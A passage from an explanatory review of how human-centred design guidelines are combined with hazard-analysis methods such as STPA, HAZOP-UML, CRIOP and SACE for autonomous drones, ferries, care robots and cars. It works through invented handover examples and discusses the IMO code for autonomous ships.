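More than half of the requirements counted in the 70% received only partial support, which makes the figure less impressive. The paper reports that 12 requirements need revision, but its totals add up only if the number is nine. The study had few participants and didn't compare the app with a version built without the requirements, so it can't show that the requirements would help people in a fire.

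The 11 that the team could not evaluate covered things a mock-up cannot reproduce, such as poor connections, audio and recovery from a crash. Someone fleeing a fire may depend on how the app handles these, so a developer should treat them as untested and evaluate them once there is a working app.

The tests were more useful for finding particular faults. They found positive evidence for only five of the ten requirements specific to colour-blind users, mainly because people found the colour settings confusing. One participant suggested preventing users from giving two danger ratings the same colour. The settings were meant to make warnings easier to read, but they also allowed this new source of error, which a contrast check alone might have missed.

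Madugalla and colleagues numbered every guideline and requirement and recorded which came from which. If a requirement fails, a developer can trace it back to its guideline and check whether the guideline was unsuitable or the team misinterpreted it. The link also helps to catch mistakes. One guideline gives 4.5 to 1 as the contrast for text at AAA, the strictest level of the web accessibility standard. For text of ordinary size, AAA requires 7 to 1, and 4.5 to 1 is the requirement for the middle level. A developer who had copied only the number would have no reason to check it.

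Most general requirements in the MITRE guide have a reference to the research behind them, and some also have a reason. A few have neither, including the requirement that users should be able to see when information was last updated. This is sensible advice, but a developer who wants to set it aside can't look up the evidence for it.

### Trust, understanding and attention

Some requirements are hard to test however carefully a developer words them. For example, the MITRE guide requires automation to match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", which no finite number of trials could establish. Other requirements depend on a person's mental state, so testers have to measure something that correlates with it instead.

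People often show how much they trust a machine by what they let it do. Agrawal and colleagues describe a supervisor who lets an accurate drone track victims without asking, then withdraws permission in weather for which its vision software has not been suitably trained. A tester can count such changes, but more trust is not always better. People should trust the machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so a trial has to include bad advice. If operators receive 20 recommendations, four of them wrong, a requirement might be that they accept at least 14 of the 16 good ones and reject at least three of the four bad ones. These figures are invented, but both conditions are necessary, because an operator could meet the second by rejecting everything.

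Researchers often measure understanding by pausing a simulation, hiding the screens and asking questions. They might ask a drone supervisor which drone has the weakest battery, why another turned back and where it will be in two minutes. These questions cover the usual three levels of situational awareness, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The answers are better evidence than people's ratings of their own awareness, which Endsley found to be a poor guide. But *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) suggests that what people need to know changes during a mission, so a fixed list of questions may test knowledge that no longer matters.

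Averages can also mislead when several people work together. The National Academies committee points out that the person who needs a piece of information must have it, even if others on the team already do. If a ferry's remote operator knows where a casualty is but the rescue crew doesn't, the team's average score may be acceptable even though the crew is heading the wrong way.

Testers can measure attention by timing how long someone takes to respond to an alarm, or by using an eye tracker to record where the person looks. Both measures are imperfect, because people can look at a warning without taking it in. They can also fixate on one thing, such as video of a possible victim, and miss something more urgent. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) lists such fixation among four common problems for drone supervisors, along with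 too much information, a mistaken picture of the situation, and misleading colours and alarms. It also describes a tension between explaining a drone's decisions in detail and keeping the supervisor aware of the whole mission. A drone that meets a requirement to explain every decision could therefore make supervision worse. A good trial would also record what supervisors missed while reading the explanations.

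DRONELIFE (2026) reports that research from a working group on multi-drone operations found that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. An operator with two drones and constant radio calls may be busier than one with six drones and a quiet radio. Developers may choose to limit the number of drones per operator because such a limit is simple to write and inspect, but it could miss this larger source of workload. In the emergency exercise, Estelle's operator had only one ferry to look after and still found the communications too much.

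## How are guidelines combined with hazard analysis?

Interviews and simulations reveal problems that people have already met or that a scenario happens to provoke. Hazard analysts look for other problems by working systematically through what could go wrong, even if it has never happened. But they may not know why a person would miss a warning or accept bad advice, and guidelines can supply some of that knowledge.

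### STPA and unsafe control

Many hazard analyses trace accidents to parts that fail. As Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues explain in *AV-PsySafe*, STPA is instead based on the theory that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, the automation that drove the life vest away from the ferry Estelle was holding the ferry's position, as it was designed to do.

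Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. It also decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin.
2. Model the control structure. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
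3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the team works out when it would be dangerous.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The team looks for reasons why a person or machine might take each unsafe action, or why a correct command might not take effect.

In the third step, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the ferry Estelle, with a person in the water and an operator who should shut off the thrusters on that side, they might look like this:

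| How the action is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody takes it | The thrusters keep running beside the person |
| Taking it causes a hazard | The operator shuts off the thrusters while the ferry is drifting towards a bridge |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator shuts off the thrusters after the person has reached the hull |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The automation restarts the thrusters while the person is still there |

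For the fourth step, Sirgabsou and colleagues give four kinds of cause. The controller, whether a person or a machine, may fail, follow a poor decision rule, receive unsafe input or work from a wrong model of what it controls. For example, an operator may think the thrusters are off when they are on. In a second introduction, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2020), Thomas lists operator confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes of hazards that STPA can help prevent.

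When the controller is a person, a wrong model only partly explains an unsafe action. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to help analysts understand why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time. Older methods, if they considered operators at all, usually gave them a probability of error, but a designer can't tell what to change from a figure such as one mistake in 1,000 handovers. To explain the mistake, an analyst has to work out what the operator believed, which displays or past experiences led to that belief, and why the action then seemed right.

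France and Thomas tried the extension on pilots' recovery from a stall, using scenarios from Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Pilots normally recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but on flight 447 a pilot kept pulling it up. The label "pilot error" doesn't explain why a trained pilot would do that. In *Engineering for humans*, a thesis from the same year as the stall study, France also used the extension to compare how several designs would affect the operator's behaviour and, through it, safety. A team choosing between two alarm displays could use the extension to find which one makes the wrong action more tempting.

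### HAZOP for people and robots

Engineers developed HAZOP in the 1970s, and it became common in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Engineers using it combine guide words with the quantities that matter in a plant. For example, combining "more" with "temperature" prompts them to consider what happens if a vessel gets too hot. It is harder to choose what to combine the guide words with when a robot is helping somebody out of a chair.

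*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the missing elements from UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to describe systems. The analyst applies guide words to the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task, and to the messages that pass between person and robot, including physical pushes. The analyst can also apply them to the robot's changes of mode.

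Guiochet's main example is a robotic walker that helps frail people to stand, walk and sit. Standing up has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the battery has enough charge to lift the patient and then help them sit down again. With the guide word "no", the robot starts lifting on a low battery and stops partway, and the patient loses balance or falls. The analyst therefore recommended calculating the worst-case power use in advance and relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. With "other than", the battery is full but the robot registers it as low and does not start, which confuses the patient but causes no injury.

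Guiochet reports on the walker and two mobile robots with arms that work near people in factories. For each robot, one analyst considered between about 1,000 and 2,500 deviations of conditions and messages in less than half a month. For the walker, 157 of 993 deviations led to safety recommendations.

For the walker, a safety analyst and robot experts had already carried out a preliminary hazard analysis in a workshop. It found six of the 16 hazards on the final list, while HAZOP-UML found all 16. The hazards it missed included a patient falling without setting off an alarm and the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The second appeared in a single row of the HAZOP tables.

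This is good evidence that a detailed search finds more than a quick one. It is weaker evidence for HAZOP-UML in particular, because Guiochet's laboratory developed the method and trained the analysts, who worked from more detailed descriptions of the robot's use. The list of 16 contains only hazards that somebody found, so nobody knows how many both analyses missed.

### What hazard analysis adds and what it misses

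The walker's designers can follow a guideline to show the battery level and predict how long the charge will last, but this would be little help to a patient who is halfway out of a chair when the power runs out. The analyst found this problem with HAZOP-UML by following the task in order and considering what each step would need from the battery. STPA is better for finding conflicts between controllers, such as an operator who stops the thrusters and automation that restarts them. A list of guidelines could cover both kinds of problem in general, but it couldn't identify the step or command that would cause them on a particular machine.

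Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios of use and that it represents people as "controllers", which is unclear for human-robot interaction. A patient leaning on the walker, for example, may be relying on it more than controlling it. But STPA traces the causes of an accident, while HAZOP-UML stops after identifying hazards and dangerous situations.

HAZOP-UML leaves out hazards of the machine itself, such as electrocution, and its diagrams do not explicitly include surroundings such as poor light. STPA has a similar problem if the team's diagram is incomplete. A team that leaves the fire brigade out of Estelle's control structure, for example, probably won't notice that firefighters need a way to open the gate.

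Neither method supplies knowledge about people. An analyst can write "the operator does not notice the alarm" about any alarm without knowing whether this is likely or what would make it less likely. Problems that develop over months are also easy to miss in an analysis of single steps or commands. For example, an operator who rarely has to act may lose the skill to steer, even though nothing goes wrong on any particular day. Guidelines about vigilance and practice address such problems.

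### Using guidelines as questions

Guidelines can be turned into questions for the hazard analysis. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) offers a simplified method for people with little training in human factors. The method aims to achieve "80% of the results for 20% of the cost", and it complements a company's own development tools but does not necessarily replace them. Those figures are a target rather than a measured result, but a short list of good questions could plausibly help an engineer who has never considered boredom or overreliance.

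A more detailed version appeared in December 2025. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn first draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side. They then mark each point where one passes something to the other, apply general types of failure to it, adapt these to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Where an AI gives information to a person, they use seven questions:

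- Does the person intend to use the output as the designer meant, or to misuse, abuse or ignore it?
- How likely is the system to produce an acceptable output?
- Is there a pattern in its unacceptable outputs?
- Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- How does the system deal with uncertain inputs, and how does it report its own confidence?
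- Does its performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions it was built for, and slightly beyond them?

An imaginary air traffic control system, inspired by a real incident in December 2023, illustrates the method. In that incident, an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier. In the imaginary system, an AI recommends where to fit such an aircraft into the landing sequence, and the controller can accept the recommendation or use another plan.

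Larwood and colleagues use the questions to identify two possible failures. The recommended sequence might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time. They find that the second failure could lead the controller to stop paying attention to the AI, even when it is right, or to accept a sequence without understanding it. They also find two possible causes. The AI may be working with data at the edge of its operating conditions or reacting too strongly to small changes. Developers could warn the controller when the AI is near that edge, damp the changes, train controllers to judge when to trust the AI, and look for unusual patterns in the sequences they accept.

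Nobody has shown with real controllers that these questions find more hazards than an ordinary analysis. Six of the seven questions concern the machine, and none deals directly with workload, which contributed to the incident behind the example. Larwood and colleagues plan to add more sets of questions, including one on human factors. They do not offer the method as a replacement for human factors or safety engineering.

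This approach brings knowledge about people into the analysis early, while the design is still easy to change. The main risk is that the team will consider only the questions on the list. The work can also grow quickly, since seven questions about each of 20 interactions require 140 answers, and a tired team may give them little thought.

### Starting with hazards, or running both separately

A team can instead find the hazards first and then search the guidelines for remedies. That way, it spends its effort on things that could hurt people and can give a reason for each guideline it adopts. If somebody later wants to remove an expensive warning light, the team can point to the hazard that the light controls.

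With this approach, a hazard missing from the analysis never gets a remedy. Human-centred advice may also come too late to change the operator's job, so that the team adds another alarm when the problem is that one person has too much to watch. Even a sensible remedy can create new problems. One recommendation was for the walker to send a regular signal to the medical staff's control panel, with an alarm if the signal stopped. But the list of hazards also included frequent false alarms, and an unreliable network could cause more of them. Guidelines on alarms are therefore worth checking again after the team has chosen its remedies.

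The remaining option is for one group to review the design against guidelines while another analyses its hazards, and for the two to compare results. Each group can then find what the other has missed. For example, if the guideline reviewers report that nobody has planned for restarting the machine, and the hazard analysts have no scenario for it either, both groups need to address the gap.

Separate reviews cost more, and their results may be hard to match. One group may write "insufficient transparency" and the other "operator steers towards the bridge" for the same fault in a display. Agreement can also be misleading if both groups began with the same wrong assumption, such as that the operator will always be at the desk.

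For most systems it probably makes sense to let the hazard analysis set the priorities and to use guidelines as questions when looking for causes and remedies. A separate review is easiest to justify for functions where one missed hazard could kill someone.

### Example: a search drone hands over control

Suppose a drone is searching a river for a missing person while an operator several kilometres away supervises it and two others. Fog makes the drone's cameras unreliable, so it has to hand control to the operator. The system and all its figures are invented.

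The team starts with the FAA's recommendation that warnings of failure should come early enough for the user to adjust. They then ask how early that is for someone operating three drones and handling busy radio traffic.

The losses to prevent are an injury to someone on the riverbank and a failure to find the missing person. The main hazard is that the drone moves towards people, trees or cables while nobody has effective control of it. The control action is the transfer of control from the drone's software to the operator, which can be unsafe in all four ways:

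| How the transfer is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It does not happen | The software keeps control although the cameras can no longer detect cables |
| It causes a hazard | The software transfers control while the operator has no video |
| It happens at the wrong time | The software transfers control just before the drone reaches a bridge |
| A stage of it ends too soon | The software stops steering before the operator has begun |

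In the last case, the software treats pressing the "accept" button as proof that the operator is ready. France and Thomas's approach leads the team to ask why an operator would press it without being ready. The operator may have been on the radio, wanted to silence the alarm, and believed the drone was hovering because it had hovered in every training exercise. If the team had stopped at "operator accepts too early", it might only have added a reminder to the training course.

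The team then works out how much time a slower operator would need:

| Stage | Invented time |
| --- | --- |
| Notice the alarm | 3 seconds |
| Break off the radio call | 4 seconds |
| Find the right drone on the screen and locate the obstacles | 8 seconds |
| Decide what to do and move the controls | 5 seconds |
| Delay on the radio link | 1 second |
| Total | 21 seconds |

The drone is flying at 8 metres per second and the nearest trees are 120 metres away, so it would reach them in 15 seconds, but the operator needs 21. If the drone slowed to 4 metres per second when its cameras began to deteriorate, it would take 30 seconds to reach the trees, which appears to leave nine seconds to spare.

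That margin may not be real. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver who took over an automated car needed about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. Flying a drone is a different task, but the figure is a warning that a person can move the controls well before having proper control. The team therefore decides to remove the deadline as far as possible by making the drone stop and hover. It writes this requirement:

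"When the cameras become unreliable, the drone shall stop within 20 metres, hold its position to within 2 metres, and keep control until the operator has confirmed the direction of the nearest obstacle. If the operator does not confirm this within 120 seconds, the drone shall climb to a preset safe height and fly home."

Hovering depends on satellite positioning, so the team needs another requirement for a drone that loses its cameras and satellite positioning at the same time.

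To test the requirement, the team gives 12 operators five unexpected handovers each, with radio calls and two other drones to watch. The drone has to meet its limits every time, and no operator may steer towards an obstacle after taking over. Even if all 60 handovers succeed, the results can't reasonably rule out a failure rate as high as 5%. This figure comes from a common rule of thumb, which is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure (3/60). The true uncertainty is greater because each operator takes part five times. If 5% is too high for flights near searchers, the team needs more trials or a design that depends less on the operator.

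The analysis also shows that one guideline would be harmful here. The ISO provision that someone must deliberately restart a robot after a failure suits a factory robot arm, which can safely stay stopped. But if the hovering drone lost its radio link, nobody could restart it, and it would hover until its battery ran out and then fall, perhaps onto the searchers. The team should set the provision aside for a drone in the air and record the reason. They should still apply it on the ground, where a drone that restarted by itself could injure somebody changing the battery.

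### Should a hazard include stress or surveillance?

STPA can cover any loss that matters to the people concerned, not only death and injury. Some authors use this or a similar freedom to treat other kinds of harm as hazards.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a British white paper on robots for radioactive and other dangerous places, recommends that hazard assessments include "ethical hazards". The term comes from BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and covers anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Examples include deception, job loss and dehumanisation of operators. The white paper recommends looking for these hazards early, when they are easier to correct, and repeating the analysis if the mission, users or software change.

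This wider search can change how a team applies human-centred guidelines. One provision in the taxonomy of Mavridou and colleagues is that an autonomous teammate should monitor the people it works with. According to the white paper, such monitoring must not become surveillance. An eye tracker might show that a drone operator has stopped watching the screen, but a manager could use the same records to punish short breaks. Operators might then try to look attentive, which would make the records less useful for safety. The team could limit this risk by using the data only for immediate alerts and deleting them after the flight.

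Sirgabsou and colleagues apply STPA to psychological harm from automated cars. In their hypothetical example, a brake fault makes a car swerve from side to side during a lane change. The driver asks to take over, but the car refuses and displays a message too vague to understand in the time available. The car avoids a collision, so an analysis limited to physical injury might find little wrong. Sirgabsou and colleagues count the driver's fear and loss of trust as losses and trace them to the swerving, the vague message and the refusal.

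They also adapt the car industry's method for rating risks. Their levels run from A, the least demanding, to D, and depend on how long the psychological effect lasts, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver or the car can deal with it. They rate the swerving car A, partly because they consider the situation simple to control. That seems too low, since the car has just prevented the driver from taking over. If they had rated the situation as difficult to control, the level in their own table would have been C.

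One of their safety goals in this example is that the car must comply with a driver's request to take over. But the car may have refused because it calculated that the driver would not have enough time to take over safely. Complying might then relieve the driver's fear but cause a crash. Sirgabsou and colleagues recognise such conflicts but leave the trade-offs to other work. In this case the best remedy might be a clearer message, such as "Brake fault. The car is steering. You can take over in ten seconds." This would give the driver some reassurance without handing over control too soon.

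Including psychological harm in hazard analysis is reasonable, particularly because frightened people may override a machine that is behaving safely. But psychological harm is hard to measure. Sirgabsou and colleagues worked through one invented scenario and did not validate their ratings, which assume a driver in an average psychological state. Until better measures exist, a team would do well to list such harms separately, so that many minor annoyances don't distract it from a possible death.

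### Putting the results into the safety case

Hawkins and colleagues' method for building a safety case, known as SACE, has eight stages. The results of the drone analysis would enter at five of them:

| Stage | What the drone team would supply |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Operating context | The weather limits, and the fact that one operator supervises three drones |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The unsafe transfers of control |
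| 3. Safe operating concept | The requirement to stop, hover and wait for confirmation |
| 7. Operation outside the intended conditions | The time budget for the handover, and the plan for an operator who does not respond |
| 8. Verification | The results of the 60 test handovers |

At the second stage, a hazardous scenario combines what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. To find such scenarios, analysts compare the real situation with the machine's internal record of it. For example, a robot may register a clear path and continue at full speed when there is an object in its way. Hawkins and colleagues' example table has no column for what a human supervisor believes. A team analysing a handover should add one, because the operator may believe that a drone is hovering when it is moving, even if the drone's software registers the movement correctly.

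The third stage provides sentence patterns for requirements, including one like the pattern Nelson and colleagues used for their drone. These patterns make requirements clearer, but not necessarily testable. One example in the guidance is that an insulin pump's alarms "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses. That is a sensible human-centred aim, but a tester would need a measure, such as a limit on the number of alarms per shift, to know whether the pump had met it.

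The seventh stage contains the most advice about people. Hawkins and colleagues cover the time a handover takes and the familiar problems of poor vigilance, fading skills and unclear authority. They add that people may override a machine that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing. Within a safety method, these points give the team things to investigate. For the drone, the team should address unclear authority by checking that the screen always shows who is steering.

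SACE also requires an argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough, supported by evidence such as an independent review or simulations. A separate comparison with guidelines could be part of that evidence. If reviewers checked the drone against all 21 of Mavridou and colleagues' subcategories and found only one new hazard, the team would have some reason to be confident in its list, though not proof that it was complete enough.

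Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers often make this decision on behalf of the people who bear the risk, and want developers to document and communicate the basis for it. In the drone example, those people include the searchers on the riverbank, who may not know about the 5% in the team's calculation.

### Checking assumptions about people after launch

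The drone's safety case depends on assumptions about its operators, such as that each one supervises three drones and looks for obstacles before taking over. These assumptions may no longer be true after a year of operation. SACE does not cover safety activities after deployment. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson write in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that much of the guidance on safety cases has concentrated on design, and that current practice handles safety in operation significantly less well.

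*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025), prepared for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, proposes a way to keep such assumptions under review. Designers or evaluators use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how features of a design help people anticipate events and stay in control in different scenarios. They record the conditions under which each assumption holds. They can repeat the process when they update the safety case, or at other times to look for signs that the case needs revision.

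For the drone, one such condition would be that the operator supervises no more than three drones. If the rescue service bought a fourth, the team would have to repeat the time budget and the trials before the operator took it on. A less obvious sign might appear in the flight records, such as operators taking eight seconds to confirm the nearest obstacle in the first month but only one second by the sixth. They might have become more skilled, but they might also be pressing the button without looking. The team could find out by hiding the display during a drill and asking where the obstacle is. If operators didn't know, the team would have to redesign the confirmation and withdraw the claim that it shows they are ready to take control.

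## How is this done for ships and road vehicles?

The shipping and car industries both combine human-centred guidance with hazard analysis, but they have turned different parts of this combination into rules. Shipping companies, like the drone team, can choose and train their operators, and a ship in trouble can often stop and wait. Car makers must design for almost anyone with a driving licence, and a driver on a motorway may have to take back control within seconds.

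### A log in the canal

Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022), in *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, studied milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry for a canal in Trondheim. Its designers had planned for a safety operator on board. The researchers moved this role to a control centre ashore and, while the centre's screens were still a prototype, looked for problems the move would cause.

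They adapted CRIOP, the method that Park and colleagues later used for the ferry Estelle. Engineers developed CRIOP for the oil and gas industry in 1990. The team compares a control room with checklists of good practice, then works through several critical scenarios with the people who will operate it. A full study takes several days.

For each scenario, the team draws a timeline of events. Wherever the operator is involved, they ask what could go wrong and whether the operator could notice the problem, interpret it, decide what to do and do it. If anything in the design or organisation would make this harder, they record it as a "weak point" and then look for a remedy.

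The scenario for the ferry milliAmpere2 came from a conventional hazard analysis. The technology company Zeabuz had already listed the ferry's critical situations, with help from DNV, a company that certifies ships. One was the moment when the automation signals a person to take over. Hoem and colleagues chose a case in which a partly submerged log blocks the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator ashore, who has to assess the situation and can switch to manual control.

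The researchers held the workshop online because of the pandemic and had only two hours. They used a single scenario, showed screenshots instead of a live simulation, and merged the separate steps into one brainstorm. They invited mariners, engineers, designers and people who work with driverless shuttle buses. Twelve people took part, four of them from the design and engineering team. The actual users could not take part because no such centre was operating yet and nobody had agreed what qualifications its operators would need.

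The group found these weak points, among others:

- The ferry's plan of operations did not define the shore operator's responsibilities, including when to step in.
- The project had no overall plan for alarms, and a message on a screen would not be enough.
- Messages appeared in a lower corner of the screen when they should have been in the centre.
- The display did not outline the object that the ferry had detected, so an operator could misjudge which object was in the way.
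- Nobody had worked out what would happen after the ferry reached a "safe state", such as lying at anchor, or who would collect the passengers.
- Operators had no system for reporting accidents and near misses.

The workshop identified a possible need for two-way communication with the ferry, and for automatic fire detection and sprinklers on its upper side. The ferry had none of these, and adding them to a finished vessel would be difficult and expensive.

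Hoem and colleagues report that the earlier hazard analysis had not identified these weak points. The comparison makes CRIOP look slightly better than it should, because the earlier analysis assumed a safety operator on board and did mention several of the hazards that the workshop raised. The participants later confirmed that they believed the results, but they may still have missed something. They also had time to reflect on what an operator should do, and an operator alone with an alarm sounding might act differently.

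The researchers consider STPA too demanding for such an early stage of design. They also criticise a 2019 STPA study of two urban ferries that left out the shore control centre and found hazards only in the technology, the surroundings and the passengers. But the analysts chose to leave the centre out, and STPA would have allowed them to include the operator. A team using either method needs to include the control centre in the system from the start.

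### Why one method may not be enough

CRIOP concentrates on the operator, but a control centre can also fail because its link to the ship breaks. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, compared 15 methods by the kinds of hazard they cover. Their example is a ship entering a difficult harbour, where an operator ashore may have to adjust the automation's decisions or steer the ship directly. They sorted the sources of hazard into four categories:

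- Data communication, such as a disturbed link with no backup.
- The human-machine interface, meaning technical faults such as a broken display.
- The human operator, who may misread data, forget an action or lack the skill to steer by joystick.
- The intended functionality, meaning a design that works as specified but is inadequate. Examples are small text, too much information, or no proper warning that the data are out of date. This category also includes misuse that designers could reasonably have foreseen.

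The table condenses their ratings and combines the two technical categories. "Yes" means a method covers the category directly or researchers have extended it to do so. RBAT is a risk assessment tool that the European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned for autonomous ships. FRAM models how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause problems. Automation Risks is a method from the car industry. The five methods in the last row analyse human error and reliability.

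| Method | Technical faults | Operator | Inadequate design and misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA, HAZOP, fault trees, Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure mode and effects analysis, event trees, FRAM | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBAT, Automation Risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| CRIOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHERPA, THERP, SLIM, Petro-HRA, APOA | No | Yes | No |

Because of these gaps, Neurohr and colleagues suggest combining methods. A team that used only RBAT might plan for a lost link and a frozen screen but overlook an operator who misreads the ship's speed. Adding FRAM would cover all the categories. The alternative is a single method with suitable extensions for all of them, such as STPA.

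These ratings are experts' preliminary judgements and do not show how well a method covers a category. Some also look too strict. Participants in the CRIOP workshop noticed that fire detection was missing, which is a technical gap. Neurohr and colleagues give RBAT no credit for operator hazards in their table, but they explain that it considers an operator's workload and response time when it rates safeguards. RBAT seems to treat the operator mainly as a protection against hazards and less as a possible source of them.

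Neurohr and colleagues also want to store the hazards that each team finds in a shared database, so that later teams can reuse them. This would save work on common problems, but a team with a ready-made list for port entrances may not ask what is unusual about its own harbour.

### The human element in the maritime code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. Member states will try it out first, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The current code covers only cargo ships, so it does not apply to passenger ferries such as Estelle and milliAmpere2.

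The clause on human-centred design in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is a single sentence. Designers should take account of the expected users' characteristics, competence, tasks and working environment, and continue to do so throughout the system's life. A shipbuilder could agree with all of this and still not know what to build. Other chapters are more specific:

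- Operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and take responsibility.
- The means of overriding automatic or remote navigation should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate.
- Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and the ship and the control centre should both show which one it is.
- Where practicable, one situation should cause no more than one alert, and audible alerts should guide the operator to the right screen.
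- Watchkeeping duties should be of a kind that keeps people attentive.
- Remote operators should help to validate the system in realistic scenarios before it gets its certificates.

An inspector could check some of these points quickly, for example by trying to steer the ship from two places at once. "Ample time" is harder to check, because IMO gives no figure. The developer would have to work out a time for each kind of handover, as the drone team did.

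IMO also recommends that crew and remote operators always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Endsley's work on people who supervise reliable automation suggests that no operator can be sure of meeting this recommendation after a quiet night. Developers would do better to assume that operators will sometimes be slow to take over, and to design the ship to stay safe until they do.

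Hazard analysis is part of the approval process. The company seeking approval submits a risk assessment and a summary of who or what performs each task in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should let the authority evaluate the operators' workload. If the company later adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind that approval.

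IMO refers to several methods of risk assessment, including STPA and RBAT. The examples of hazards in the same chapter include software failure, cyber incidents and fire, but not operators' mistakes. A company that chose RBAT would therefore have good reason to add a method that deals with people.

The code does not cover some human matters. According to a negotiating paper published by the Council of the EU, IMO considers the labour and social issues of remote operators to be the International Labour Organization's responsibility. National authorities can go further than IMO. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* requires people who operate uncrewed vessels under the British Workboat Code to hold the certificates specified in that code.

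### Why controllability is hard to judge

Car engineers have long included the driver in their hazard analysis. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, they rate each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, which engineers call "controllability". The three ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, on the scale from A to D that Sirgabsou and colleagues adapted.

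The assumption about the driver can greatly change the level a fault gets. A steering fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation gets level B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm. If fewer than 90% could, it gets level D, which demands much more work.

Suppose a lane-keeping system stops steering on a bend. A driver with both hands on the wheel may correct the car at once, while one who has been reading may not look up in time. The rating therefore depends on what drivers do while the system is working. Because people pay less attention to automation that rarely fails, making the fault rarer may also make it harder for drivers to control.

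Monkhouse (2022) argues in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that automation calls into question the use of human control as a main defence against hazards. Engineers therefore need to reconsider what controllability means when a person and a machine share the driving.

Frizell and Weir (2024) point out in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that automation is likely to fail suddenly and in complex situations, so people have to step in when they are least able to help. They are especially critical of Level 3 in the car industry's six-level scale of automation. They describe it as requiring the driver to monitor the car, but a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road and must respond when the car signals them to take over. This strengthens their argument, because a driver who has not been watching has more to catch up on.

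Frizell and Weir would skip Level 3 for long drives. They prefer a car that either leaves the driver in charge or can pull over by itself if the driver is not ready to take over. This is close to Young and Stanton's "cliff-edge" principle. They are more cautious about warships, where battle damage could force even a highly automated system to hand over control at short notice. Their paper is an opinion piece without measurements, but its argument fits Endsley's findings on supervision.

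Manufacturers can test controllability with drivers, but a convincing test needs many of them. By the rule of thumb in the drone example, showing that at least 99% of drivers can cope would take about 300 drivers without a single failure. Even then, drivers in a test know that something may happen, so they may be more alert than on a routine drive home from work.

### Monkhouse's method for shared control

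Monkhouse divides driving into "behavioural competencies", the things someone or something must be able to do for the journey to be safe. They range from strategic tasks, such as choosing a route, through manoeuvres, such as changing lane, to direct control of the steering and brakes. Others cover what must happen before and after the drive.

The hazard analysis follows the steps of STPA, with some additions. The analyst selects the competencies that matter for the feature and decides whether the driver or the car is responsible for each. Monkhouse also supplies a model of the driver and vehicle to use as the control structure, focused questions for finding loss scenarios, and a pattern for putting the results into a safety case.

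For shared control, the most useful addition is deciding who is responsible for each competency. For example, an ambulance might approach from behind while a motorway system is steering the car and keeping its distance. If the designers expect the driver to notice the ambulance and the driver expects the car to, the car may not move out of the way. An analyst who looked only for steering faults would miss this problem.

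Monkhouse tried the method on features with different levels of automation, working alone on driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation. These examples included a highway assist system, which the thesis also uses to explain the method, and an automatic lane keeping system. For the lane keeping system, Monkhouse analysed the transfer of control as a separate control action, alongside the car's choice of path and speed. Engineers at the driverless-vehicle company Oxbotica took part in the analysis of a highly automated vehicle.

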